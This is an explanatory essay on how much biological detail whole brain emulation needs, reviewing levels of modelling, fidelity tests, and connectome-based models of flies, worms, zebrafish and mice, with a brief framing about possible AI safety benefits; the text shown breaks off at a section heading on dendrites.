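# How much biological detail brain emulation needs, and what that means for AI safety

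## What is a whole brain emulation, and when is it detailed enough?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that matches a brain's behaviour by reproducing the whole brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. In the usual proposal, machines slice a preserved brain and image the slices finely enough to show the contacts between cells. Software turns the images into a model, which then runs with a real or simulated body. No one has done this for a human, and the existing models of worms and flies fall well short of the animals.

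Neuroscientists want to use emulations to test their theories, and clinicians want to use them to try out treatments. Some people also hope emulations will benefit AI safety, because an artificial mind copied from a human brain might start with human values, which developers have to train into other AI systems.

A model that followed every molecule in a brain would need a computer far beyond any in prospect, so emulation is feasible only if its builders can leave out most of the biology. The level of detail they choose determines what they must scan, what the emulation costs and how closely it resembles the original. Two documents are the main references on this question. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap drawn up after a workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews developments over the following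 seventeen years.

### The parts of a brain and how fast they act

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and send signals on. Most signal by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and travel along a fibre called the axon. Many neurons in the human cortex spike only a few times a second at rest.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and receptors on the far side respond within milliseconds with a small change in voltage. Repeated use makes a synapse stronger or weaker for tens of milliseconds to several seconds. Dendrites are the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its synapses. Voltages in a branch rise and fall over milliseconds to tenths of a second, and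 some branches produce their own local spikes.

Glial cells are the brain cells that are not neurons. They insulate axons and regulate the chemical surroundings of synapses. The internal signal researchers most often record in them, a rise in calcium, takes seconds or longer. Neuromodulators are chemical signals, such as noradrenaline, dopamine or the neuropeptides, that alter the responses of many neurons. According to simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, a single release of dopamine may be detectable 20 micrometres away and fades by half in about 100 milliseconds. But the states that neuromodulators help bring about, such as alertness or low mood, can last for hours.

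Plasticity is lasting change in synapses or neurons caused by activity, and long-term memory depends on it. Synapses change strength over minutes to hours. The small spines that carry many of them can appear or vanish within days, and dendrites grow and retract their tips over months. The brain's update rules describe how activity and chemistry produce these changes. A model that omits these rules is a frozen emulation. Its synapses never change, so it cannot form lasting memories.

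An ion channel, one of the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents, opens in about a tenth of a millisecond. Ten years of a life is more than a trillion times longer. This range of timescales is one reason why the question of how much detail an emulation needs has no single answer.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it. An emulation reproduces the causes as well. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference formally. Let the brain have a state x(t), and let it move to its next state under an input I by some rule f, so that

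x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with outward behaviour O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X and rule F. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as the brain's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The definition doesn't specify which variables belong in the brain's state x, and most of the dispute about biological detail is about which ones to include.

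Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace, or report that it had none.

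Neuroscience has a less obvious version of the same problem. Different parameter settings in a neuron model often give nearly the same output, so a good fit to recordings does not prove that the model has the right mechanism. A wrong mechanism tends to show only in conditions that the fitting data did not cover, and an emulated person would spend most of their life in such conditions.

### A ladder of levels

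Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels of detail in order, adapting a scheme that John Fiala brought to the workshop.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as units, and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons |
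| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons that fire, with changing synaptic states |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in segments of each neuron |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how the proteins fit together |
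| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

More detailed emulations need far more computing power but simpler theory. An emulation at level 10 would need little theory beyond known physics, but it would require a computer too powerful to build. Level 2 takes little computing power, but the builder needs a theory of what each brain region does, which nobody has.

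Answers to an informal poll at the workshop centred on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about less detailed levels, and two suspected that early emulations would need elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that a full account of what neurons compute probably needed at least level 6. These were guesses by a small invited group nearly two decades ago, so they are weak evidence about how much detail emulation needs.

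An emulation can work at a level above the physics only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that simpler rules at some level can summarise everything below it. Lasers have scale separation, because a few large-scale equations describe their light accurately without tracking individual atoms. Digital computers have it too, because one can copy what a chip does with its bits without simulating the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids don't, so predicting their large-scale behaviour requires simulating the small-scale motion.

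Sandberg and Bostrom list scale separation in the brain as an assumption. They suggest it might hold at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal and strength might replace the chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. If it held nowhere, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. They also mention that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decision, which might seem to count against scale separation. This looks to me like a reason to keep individual neurons in the model rather than stop at level 3, but it has no bearing on whether the model must include detail below the neuron.

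### The minimum standard

What would a model have to contain to count as an emulation at all? The website of the 2025 report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a short list for what it terms a minimal brain emulation. The model must

- cover approximately all the neurons,
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses,
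- include a diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, which have no spatial extent and sum all their inputs in one place,
- run at the time scale of spikes.

The list includes neither long-term plasticity nor neuromodulators, so an emulation without them could pass. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a human emulation without any synaptic change would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues would not call such a model faithful either. Meeting their minimum only makes a model a candidate, and they treat its accuracy as something to measure separately.

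The preprint of the report sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 90% of the neurons, and the website later raises it to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The volume condition matters because a model could meet either neuron threshold without including the brainstem, thalamus or hypothalamus. By the preprint's counts, the human cortex and cerebellum alone hold about 85 of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

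Schons, one of the report's co-authors, uses a much stricter standard in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. There, a "biologically faithful" emulation must include full growth and pruning of connections, neurons divided into many compartments, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body. Schons notes that no official definition exists. Readers therefore don't learn much from a claim that someone has "emulated" a brain unless they know which criteria the model meets.

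### When a detail needs its own place in the model

Even if an experiment shows that a feature of the brain, such as a glial signal or a receptor protein, affects behaviour, it does not follow that an emulation must include that feature. Arguments about detail often make this inference, and understanding why it fails makes much of the disagreement about emulation easier to sort out.

Suppose a neuron's response r depends on the variables x that a model already tracks and on some further detail d, so that r = f(x, d). If d hardly varies, or if x determines it, then r is effectively a function of x alone, and the modeller can fit that function to recordings. The model can then omit d, even if d strongly affects the response. But if d varies in a way that nothing else in the model predicts, r will differ for the same x at different times or in different people, and no fixed parameter can capture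 that variation.

If a detail differs between people but stays constant within each person, the emulation needs one measured value for each person or cell. If the detail changes over time, the emulation needs a variable for it and a rule for how that variable changes.

Even ion channels, which cause a neuron to fire, can be absorbed into a model's fitted parameters. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron represents the channels explicitly. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich reduced it to two variables and a handful of fitted parameters. In a comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the reduced model uses about a hundredth of the arithmetic and shows 21 typical features of neural firing, compared with 19 for the original. But the comparison covered only current entering at the cell body, so it gives no reason to think that the same simplification works for dendrites.

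A scan can infer some properties of synapses from their shape, but perhaps not all. The strength of a synapse depends on its receptors, which an ordinary electron microscope cannot identify. In work that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a landmark, Holler and colleagues measured synapses electrically in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged them, and found that size reliably predicts strength. To that extent, a scan can use size, which it already records, instead of detecting receptors. Some synapses, however, are silent. They lack AMPA receptors and do not respond normally until suitable stimulation switches them on. Sandberg and Bostrom report that silent synapses look the same as active ones in micrographs. If that is right, no model built from shape alone can tell them apart, and the scan has to detect the AMPA receptors.

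Evidence from drugs and genes needs the same care. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the effects of antidepressants, benzodiazepines and a variant in the gene for the enzyme COMT as grounds for thinking that the update rules are sensitive to molecular detail. Benzodiazepines do impair the formation of memories, so the receptors they act on clearly affect memory. But this doesn't show whether those receptors vary enough to matter in an undrugged brain, independently of everything else in the model. The COMT variant differs between people but stays the same for life, so a genetic test could supply it as a single setting, provided that someone knows which parameters it should change.

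A fitted parameter deserves less confidence than its fit suggests, because it can stand in for a biological detail only under conditions where the relationship between the two holds. A synapse model fitted to a waking animal may fail in sleep, under stress or after a month of new experience, because chemistry that was steady during the recordings has changed. Builders can therefore safely treat fewer details as constants if the emulation is to live a longer and more varied life.

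### Enough for which purpose?

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn, but does not reproduce any particular person. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. A species generic emulation could in principle use typical values for many details, such as the receptor densities of each cell type, and perhaps even wiring that follows the statistics of human brains without copying one of them. An individual emulation needs the actual connections and connection strengths that store that person's memories.

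An emulation may not need to capture everything that affects behaviour, though. Scanning a preserved brain loses its ongoing activity, including whatever the person was holding in mind. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to cause amnesia for the time just before the scan. They point to people who recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, which had temporarily stopped their brain activity. Those people's thoughts had affected their behaviour at the time, but they remained themselves after losing them.

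The detail an emulation needs depends as much on how long it runs as on whose brain it emulates. For one minute of conversation, it needs spikes, synapses and short-term changes in synaptic strength. It can probably leave out lasting plasticity, since working memory may rest on continuing activity. The 2026 essay puts the useful life of a frozen emulation at seconds or minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation that runs for a few days could still leave out the birth of new neurons, which takes more than a week to have consequences. Over ten years, almost no slow process is safe to leave out, and the update rules become the main thing to get right.

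### The brain's own noise as a tolerance

No emulation could match its original spike for spike for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the emulation and the original can grow until their activity no longer matches. But an animal's own neurons also respond differently each time it sees the same picture, because synapses are unreliable and the brain is already in a different state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose that a model's error only needs to be smaller than this natural variation, so that the emulation behaves in one of the ways the original might have.

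Some critics see the brain's noise as an obstacle to emulation. A Scientific American article on the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to simulate rodent brain tissue, asked how deterministic software could capture the unpredictable mistakes found at every level of life. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a program can draw random numbers, and that an emulation needs noise of the right size and kind but does not have to reproduce the same random events. Their reply seems sound unless the apparent noise carries information, in which case the emulation would have to model that information too.

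A more serious difficulty is that small, consistent errors add up faster than noise. Suppose chance shifts a synapse by about σ at each step, while a slightly wrong update rule adds a constant error b. After n independent steps, the random shifts have spread to about σ√n, but the error has grown to nb. The error overtakes the noise once n exceeds (σ/b)². If the error is a tenth the size of the noise, it is too small to notice in any single trial but overtakes the noise after a hundred steps. Real synapses have mechanisms that pull them back towards a normal range, so this toy calculation overstates the problem to some degree. It still shows why passing a one-minute test is weak evidence that an emulation will stay accurate for ten years. The noise over a whole life also can't be measured, because that would require the same person to live the same life more than once.

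### Testing for fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an emulation's activity and behaviour match those of the brain it copies. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) assume that emulation will succeed and ask how its builders should choose among the many possible simplifications. Most of these choices are matters of degree. Merging the thousands of compartments in a detailed neuron model into fewer gradually increases the error, with no established point at which to stop. Halving the time step roughly doubles the computation, but too long a step makes the simulated neurons fire together in a way that the real ones do not. Simplifications that look harmless one at a time may also interact.

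Linssen and Koene propose testing the finished model at two levels. Tests of the network compare firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and the correlations between neurons. Tests of the person would draw on ordinary neuropsychology, with tasks such as holding a series of letters in memory, naming the colour of ink in which a different colour word appears, planning moves in a puzzle, and recalling private memories. The emulation's results should match the person's even where the person scores poorly, so someone with dyslexia should have an emulation with dyslexia. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests immediately after uploading, since uploading might itself change what a person wants and cares about.

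They concede that nobody has agreed on which tests to include or what score would be adequate, and that passing even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. This is partly because such tests mostly check outputs, so a good simulation could pass many of them without being an emulation.

Where a very detailed model exists, researchers can test more directly whether a particular detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and simplifying it until noticeable effects appear. Using the distinction above, researchers can remove one detail, refit everything that remains, and run both versions in conditions that weren't used for fitting. If the two versions differ by less than the brain itself varies under the same conditions, the detail can be left out, at least for runs of that length. This procedure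 requires building the more detailed model first and having recordings good enough to show that it is right, so for now it is limited to single neurons, small circuits and very small animals.

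## How much can a wiring diagram and simple neurons reproduce?

The simplest model that could count as an emulation takes its wiring from a connectome and treats every neuron as a point. Researchers can now build one for the fruit fly *Drosophila*, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons, and compare it with living flies. Such models predict some simple reflexes well. It is much harder to tell whether they reproduce what the rest of the brain is doing. Videos of simulated flies walking don't help, because a simulated body can walk realistically even when connected to an incorrect brain model.

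### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female's brain. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest common spiking point neuron. Its voltage v follows

T · dv/dt = (V_rest − v) + g

where g is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If it climbs past −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, the voltage drops back to −52, and for 2.2 milliseconds nothing can move it. When neuron j fires, the signal reaches neuron i 1.8 milliseconds later and changes i's input by

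Δg = s · n · W

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the strength of a single synapse. The change then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.

The connectome supplies n. The value of s depends on each neuron's transmitter, which software predicts from the microscope images. The model assumes that GABA and glutamate inhibit and all other transmitters excite. The voltages and time constants come from earlier work on flies. Shiu and colleagues fitted only W. They set it to 0.275 millivolts so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts part of the fly's proboscis, reaches about 80% of its maximum rate. With these values, a single synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, and around 160 must act together to make the neuron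 fire. All the neurons are identical apart from their connections, and all stay silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them.

When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The model also predicted that all ten cell types linked to feeding in earlier experiments would respond to sugar, and for eight of the ten, it was right about whether activating that type alone could make MN9 fire.

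The largest test used optogenetics, in which a genetic change makes chosen neurons fire under light. The group activated 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. Of the 95 types predicted to cause no movement, 4 did cause it. The model was therefore correct for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no movement" would have been correct for 87%, because most types don't move the proboscis.

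Some of the other predictions were less likely to be right by luck. A class of taste neurons called Ir94e was thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, but too weakly to stop the response to strong sugar, and living flies behaved the same way. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would drive the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The model was therefore more informative here than the direct connections alone.

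The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions the group could test, or 84% if the optogenetic screen is excluded. This is impressive for a model with one fitted parameter. But most of the predictions were about whether one neuron drives another, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. The network tests that Linssen and Koene propose would be far more demanding.

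The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, because every neuron in the model starts silent and Phantom has nothing to switch off. It also missed Usnea, which seems to rely on a neuropeptide. The model was still 88% accurate when W was raised by 30%, and 85% accurate when it was lowered by 30%. But treating glutamate as excitatory abolished the suppression of feeding by bitter tastes and raised the false alarms in the screen from 1% to 16%. The model therefore tolerates a fair amount of error in the strength of its synapses, but much less in their sign.

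### Training the unknown properties

Real neurons differ in properties that a connectome does not record. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) set these properties through training. Their model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each cell type has its own time constant and resting voltage, and each connection between two types has its own strength per synapse. This leaves 734 values to learn, compared with over a million in a model without the connectome.

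The group used deep learning to adjust the 734 numbers until the network could detect motion in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, then compared the trained models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The models' median prediction of whether a cell prefers light or dark was correct for all 32 cell types where experimenters had established the answer. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons that respond to movement in a particular direction.

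With the correct wiring but random cell properties, the model still got the light and dark preferences mostly right but did poorly on direction. It did no better when the group trained it with the cell types merged into one excitatory, one inhibitory and one mixed type. The differences between cell types therefore matter in this circuit, and a model like Shiu's would not capture them.

Training doesn't always find the right values, however. The group trained 50 copies of the network with the same wiring on the same task. In some, a cell type called T4c responded to upward movement, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward movement, and in a third set it had no preference. The networks with upward-responding cells performed best on the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for those with downward-responding cells. Someone who knew only the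 wiring and the task would have had little basis for deciding which direction the cell responds to in real flies.

### Brains with bodies

FlyWire doesn't include the fly's nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, which most of its movement depends on. In September 2026, the research campus HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The connectome paper appeared in *Cell*. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), from Nexithon Technologies' technology blog, reports that the connectome contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections. Only 40.1% of the connections have both ends on neurons that someone has proofread, so even this map is unfinished at the level of single synapses.

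Six months earlier, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had shown a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and searched for food. According to the blog, Eon, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected Shiu's model to NeuroMechFly, a physics model of a fly's body. Because the connectome didn't include the nerve cord, the company had to infer which movement the brain's output stood for and link the two itself. The simulated fly can't learn because its synapses never change.

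Nexithon Technologies also reports that Eon's fly achieved "91% behavior accuracy". The figure very likely comes from Shiu's 164 predictions, 91% of which held up. If so, it applies to taste and grooming circuits in a brain without a body, and is no evidence of how closely the embodied fly resembles a real one.

The male fly connectome prompted many home-made demonstrations in which fly brains appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the available source code and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. In a genuine demonstration, what the fly senses would drive its sensory neurons, the activity would pass through the connectome to the motor neurons, and the resulting movement would change what the fly senses next. Most of the demonstrations don't close this loop. The Beat Saber fly's creator acknowledged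 that it had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome's own weights, and that training could have produced the behaviour with almost any wiring.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested that last suspicion with a deliberately absurd model. They fed sensory signals from a simulated fly's body into the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for doing well, to train an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked very much like a fly. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more extensive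 analysis.

Behaviour supports a brain model only to the extent that a wrong model would have failed to produce it. In terms of probability, seeing the behaviour multiplies the odds that the model is right by

P(behaviour | right wiring) / P(behaviour | wrong wiring).

With a trained translator between brain and body, a simulated animal is almost certain to walk whether its wiring is right or wrong, so its walking is very little evidence that the wiring is right. Behaviour can still be useful evidence, but anyone who presents a walking animal should also run the simulation with the wrong wiring and report what happens.

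Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did run that control. They put Shiu's neurons, with every parameter unchanged, on a connectome of another female fly's brain and nerve cord (172,433 neurons) and placed it in the NeuroMechFly body. Two fixed, untrained rules connected brain and body. One turned smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and the other turned the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. The fly found its way round walls to 95% of the 32 odour sources. It reached 18% after the group gave every neuron new partners while keeping its number of connections and their signs.

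The wiring clearly matters here, but it contributes less than you might conclude from these numbers. It supplies the fly's attraction to the smell, while the programmers' hand-written rule steers the fly by comparing the smell on its left and right. The rule takes only one quantity from the smell circuits, the balance between neurons that favour approach and neurons that favour avoidance in a region called the mushroom body. In a smaller arena with three sources, the group removed the whole mushroom body and the fly reached none of them. When they set the balance to its normal value by hand, the fly reached all three. The rewired fly, given the same value, reached 2.55 on average.

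The activity inside the model was also badly wrong. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells respond to a given odour. In the model, 68% responded to every odour and kept firing after the input stopped. The cause was one class of neurons that the model treats as strongly excitatory. In the animal, much of their excitation passes through electrical synapses, direct junctions between cells that the connectome doesn't show. When Minnick and colleagues cut the output of this class to 15% of its original level, the response fell into the normal range. Yet the simulated fly had found nearly every odour source without that correction, so its behaviour looked right even though the activity behind it was off by a factor of about ten.

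The same group drove 15 pathways whose function is known from experiments, and seven met pass criteria the group had written in advance. A pathway tended to work if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. Several failures had identifiable causes. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump didn't drive the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because in the animal the two share an electrical synapse that the model lacked. Adding an equivalent connection by hand restored the response. Two types of steering neuron turned the fly the wrong way. In the animal, these neurons turn the body partly by suppressing the legs on one side, but the model network was silent and had no activity to suppress. With some background activity from the smell receptors, one of the two types steered correctly from both sides.

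*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the fly larva, where the number and strength of each neuron's connections determine the overall response and the exact wiring determines where the input goes.

A better body would remove some of the guesswork. Janelia researchers presented one at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington in November 2026, which Xu (2026) reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fruit fly's movement"). They connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and likewise connected thousands of bristles and other sensors that send signals to the nervous system. They then combined this body with the connectome in a machine-learning model. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the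 nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. This is better evidence than realistic walking because it tests what particular neurons cause. But this model also uses machine learning, and a run with shuffled wiring would show how much of the turning is due to the connectome. The researchers have not yet released the model.

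### The worm that nobody has emulated

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, no one has faithfully emulated the worm. Sceptics often cite this, as do some people who work on emulation. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng concludes from it that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

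The most complete attempt so far is probably BAAIWorm, which a Chinese group published in 2024. It uses multi-compartment neurons, whose branches can have their own voltages, and the group adjusted the network so that its activity resembled recordings from real worms. The network drives a simulated soft body, which moves through a simulated environment and feeds sensations back to the network. The virtual worm approaches food in a zigzag, as real worms do. Given the digital sphinx, though, the zigzag alone is weak evidence that the simulated neurons are doing what the worm's neurons do. A match to the recorded activity is also weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because the group fitted the model to that activity.

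One explanation for why the worm has been so difficult is that modellers lack data. The 1986 map shows which neurons connect, but not the strength of the synapses, whether they excite or inhibit, or the electrical properties of each cell. Most worm neurons also signal with graded voltages rather than spikes, so modellers can't use a standard spiking neuron for them. The other explanation is that a wiring diagram and simple neurons leave out relevant biology. Measurements of how activity spreads between the worm's neurons differ from predictions based on its anatomy, and Shiu and colleagues take this as a sign of chemical signals that travel outside the synapses.

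A model with the measured properties of every neuron and synapse would test these explanations. It should work if only data were missing, but if biology were missing, it would fail until someone added the chemical signals. Nobody has measured those properties across the whole worm, so the lack of an emulation is compatible with either explanation, or both. The measurements of spreading activity do favour some missing biology, but part of their disagreement with the wiring diagram could arise because a synapse count is a poor guide to a synapse's strength or sign. Deng proposes recording the chemical identity of every connection and imaging whole worms as they behave, which would help whichever explanation is right.

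The fly seems to have succeeded where the worm failed because people have held the two animals to different standards. Shiu's model got its 91% mostly by predicting which neurons drive which others in two reflexes. No one would call a worm model an emulation for doing that, so by that standard the fly has not been emulated either.

### Why wiring leaves activity open

Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a steady three-part pattern that moves food through the stomach. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed with a computer model that many different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties give nearly the same rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a version of the model with only three cells, which inhibit one another through seven synapses.

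The later paper *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used a more abstract model and collected simulated circuits that produced the rhythm and matched its typical timing and order of bursts. Across that collection, 7 of the 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of the values the search allowed, which suggests how loose the constraint is.

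A circuit that works with many settings may not need exact ones, which helps emulation, but it tolerates some changes better than others. The main result of the work on the three-cell circuit is that the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own ion channels. A connectome contains some information about synapses but almost none about ion channels, to which the rhythm is more sensitive.

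*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a theory of how much a connectome constrains a network's activity. Their 2024 preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describes the set-up, which uses two artificial networks. The "teacher" stands in for a brain. The "student" has the same connections as the teacher but starts with different neuron and synapse properties, and the researchers train it to reproduce what the teacher does. The student often learns to perform the same task with different internal activity, as Lappalainen's networks did with T4c.

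The ambiguity can disappear if researchers also record some of the teacher's neurons and train the student to match them. According to a seminar abstract listed on World Wide (2024), a small subset of neurons can be enough to make the rest of the student's activity match the teacher's, and the theory shows which neurons are most useful to record. The method is unlikely to work as well on real brains. The student and the teacher obey the same equations, whereas any model of a brain simplifies the real ones, and recordings can't correct for a process that the equations leave out.

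If a similar result holds for brains, a scan of preserved tissue would not be enough to build a point-neuron emulation. The builders would also want recordings from a living brain, ideally the same one before it was preserved.

### Predicting every neuron at once

The larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which researchers can record the whole brain cell by cell. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) used one such recording to build *ZAPBench*, a harder test than any applied to the fly models. They filmed 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old fish for two hours while it saw nine kinds of moving or flashing patterns. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must predict every neuron's activity over the next half minute. Its score is the average size of its errors.

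The group compared the models with two crude forecasts. One assumes that each neuron will continue at its recent average, and the other that it will respond as it usually does to whatever the fish is seeing. Most of the trained models beat the first. But with the short stretch of activity as input, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat the second at the end of the half minute. Errors were larger in the pallium, a region that probably supports learning and memory. Using other neurons' activity to predict a given neuron brought no clear benefit. This is odd, because neurons in a brain influence one another, and it suggests that the models were missing something important.

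Scores have improved since. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an automated search through candidate programs that found a top-performing forecaster for the benchmark. That program had no access to the fish's wiring and learned a rough substitute for it from the neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of a fully proofread connectome as a main obstacle to modelling the zebrafish brain. A connectome of the same fish is in preparation, and once it is finished, researchers can test directly how much the real connections improve the forecasts.

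ZAPBench is a stricter test than a video of a walking fly because it scores predicted neural activity, which can be wrong even when movement looks plausible. But the microscope took a frame only every 0.9 seconds and measured calcium, which follows spikes indirectly, so a model could score well without predicting any individual spike correctly. A model that only simulates the brain, rather than emulating it, can also score well. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because part of the activity is random or depends on things the experiment didn't record. A test for emulation would also need interventions, such as silencing some neurons in both the fish and the model and comparing the effects.

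### From flies to mammals

Shiu's connectome came from one fly, and the experiments that tested the model used other flies. This works because fly brains are very alike. Mineault points out that wiring patterns repeat from fly to fly and drive much of what the brain does, whereas learning accounts for a larger share of function in the mammalian cortex. If learning is stored partly in the strength of synapses, two people could have similar numbers of synapses in a circuit and quite different abilities. Researchers have tested the fly models only on what flies have in common, so no result so far shows whether an emulation can reproduce a particular individual.

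The shortcuts that made the fly models possible may not transfer either. Lappalainen and colleagues could reduce their unknowns to 734 because the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, and anatomists had already catalogued its cell types. They also knew what the circuit was for. The neuroscientist Ila Fiete, who finds the early results promising, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

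In early work on mice, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* describes networks whose starting weights reflect the measured wiring of a piece of mouse visual cortex. These networks do better than unconstrained networks on decision-making tasks, which suggests that cortical wiring is a useful starting point for a learning machine. Doing well on these tasks is different from predicting what the mouse's own neurons do, and there is little data for testing such predictions. According to Lueckmann and colleagues, one of the main benchmarks for mouse vision covers less than 0.1% of the neurons in the mouse brain.

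Fly and human neurons also differ in size. Lappalainen and colleagues justified using point neurons by noting that many cells in the fly's visual system are small enough for a single voltage to describe them well. But they divided CT1, a neuron that spans the whole optic lobe, into separate compartments because its parts act almost independently. The large neurons of the human cortex have long, branching dendrites with thousands of synapses, so models of the human brain may routinely need to divide neurons this way.

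## Do dendrites compute, and must an emulation model them?

Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the mammalian cortex, receive inputs all over their dendrites, and many of these inputs interact on a branch before their effects reach the soma, or cell body. A point neuron, which has a single voltage, can replace the cell if the branches only pass the inputs along, but an emulation may have to give parts of the dendrites their own voltages if the branches transform them. Experiments on brain slices leave little doubt that dendrites can transform their inputs. It is less clear how much they do so in a working brain, and how much of the effect a simpler model can reproduce.

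### From passive cables to local spikes

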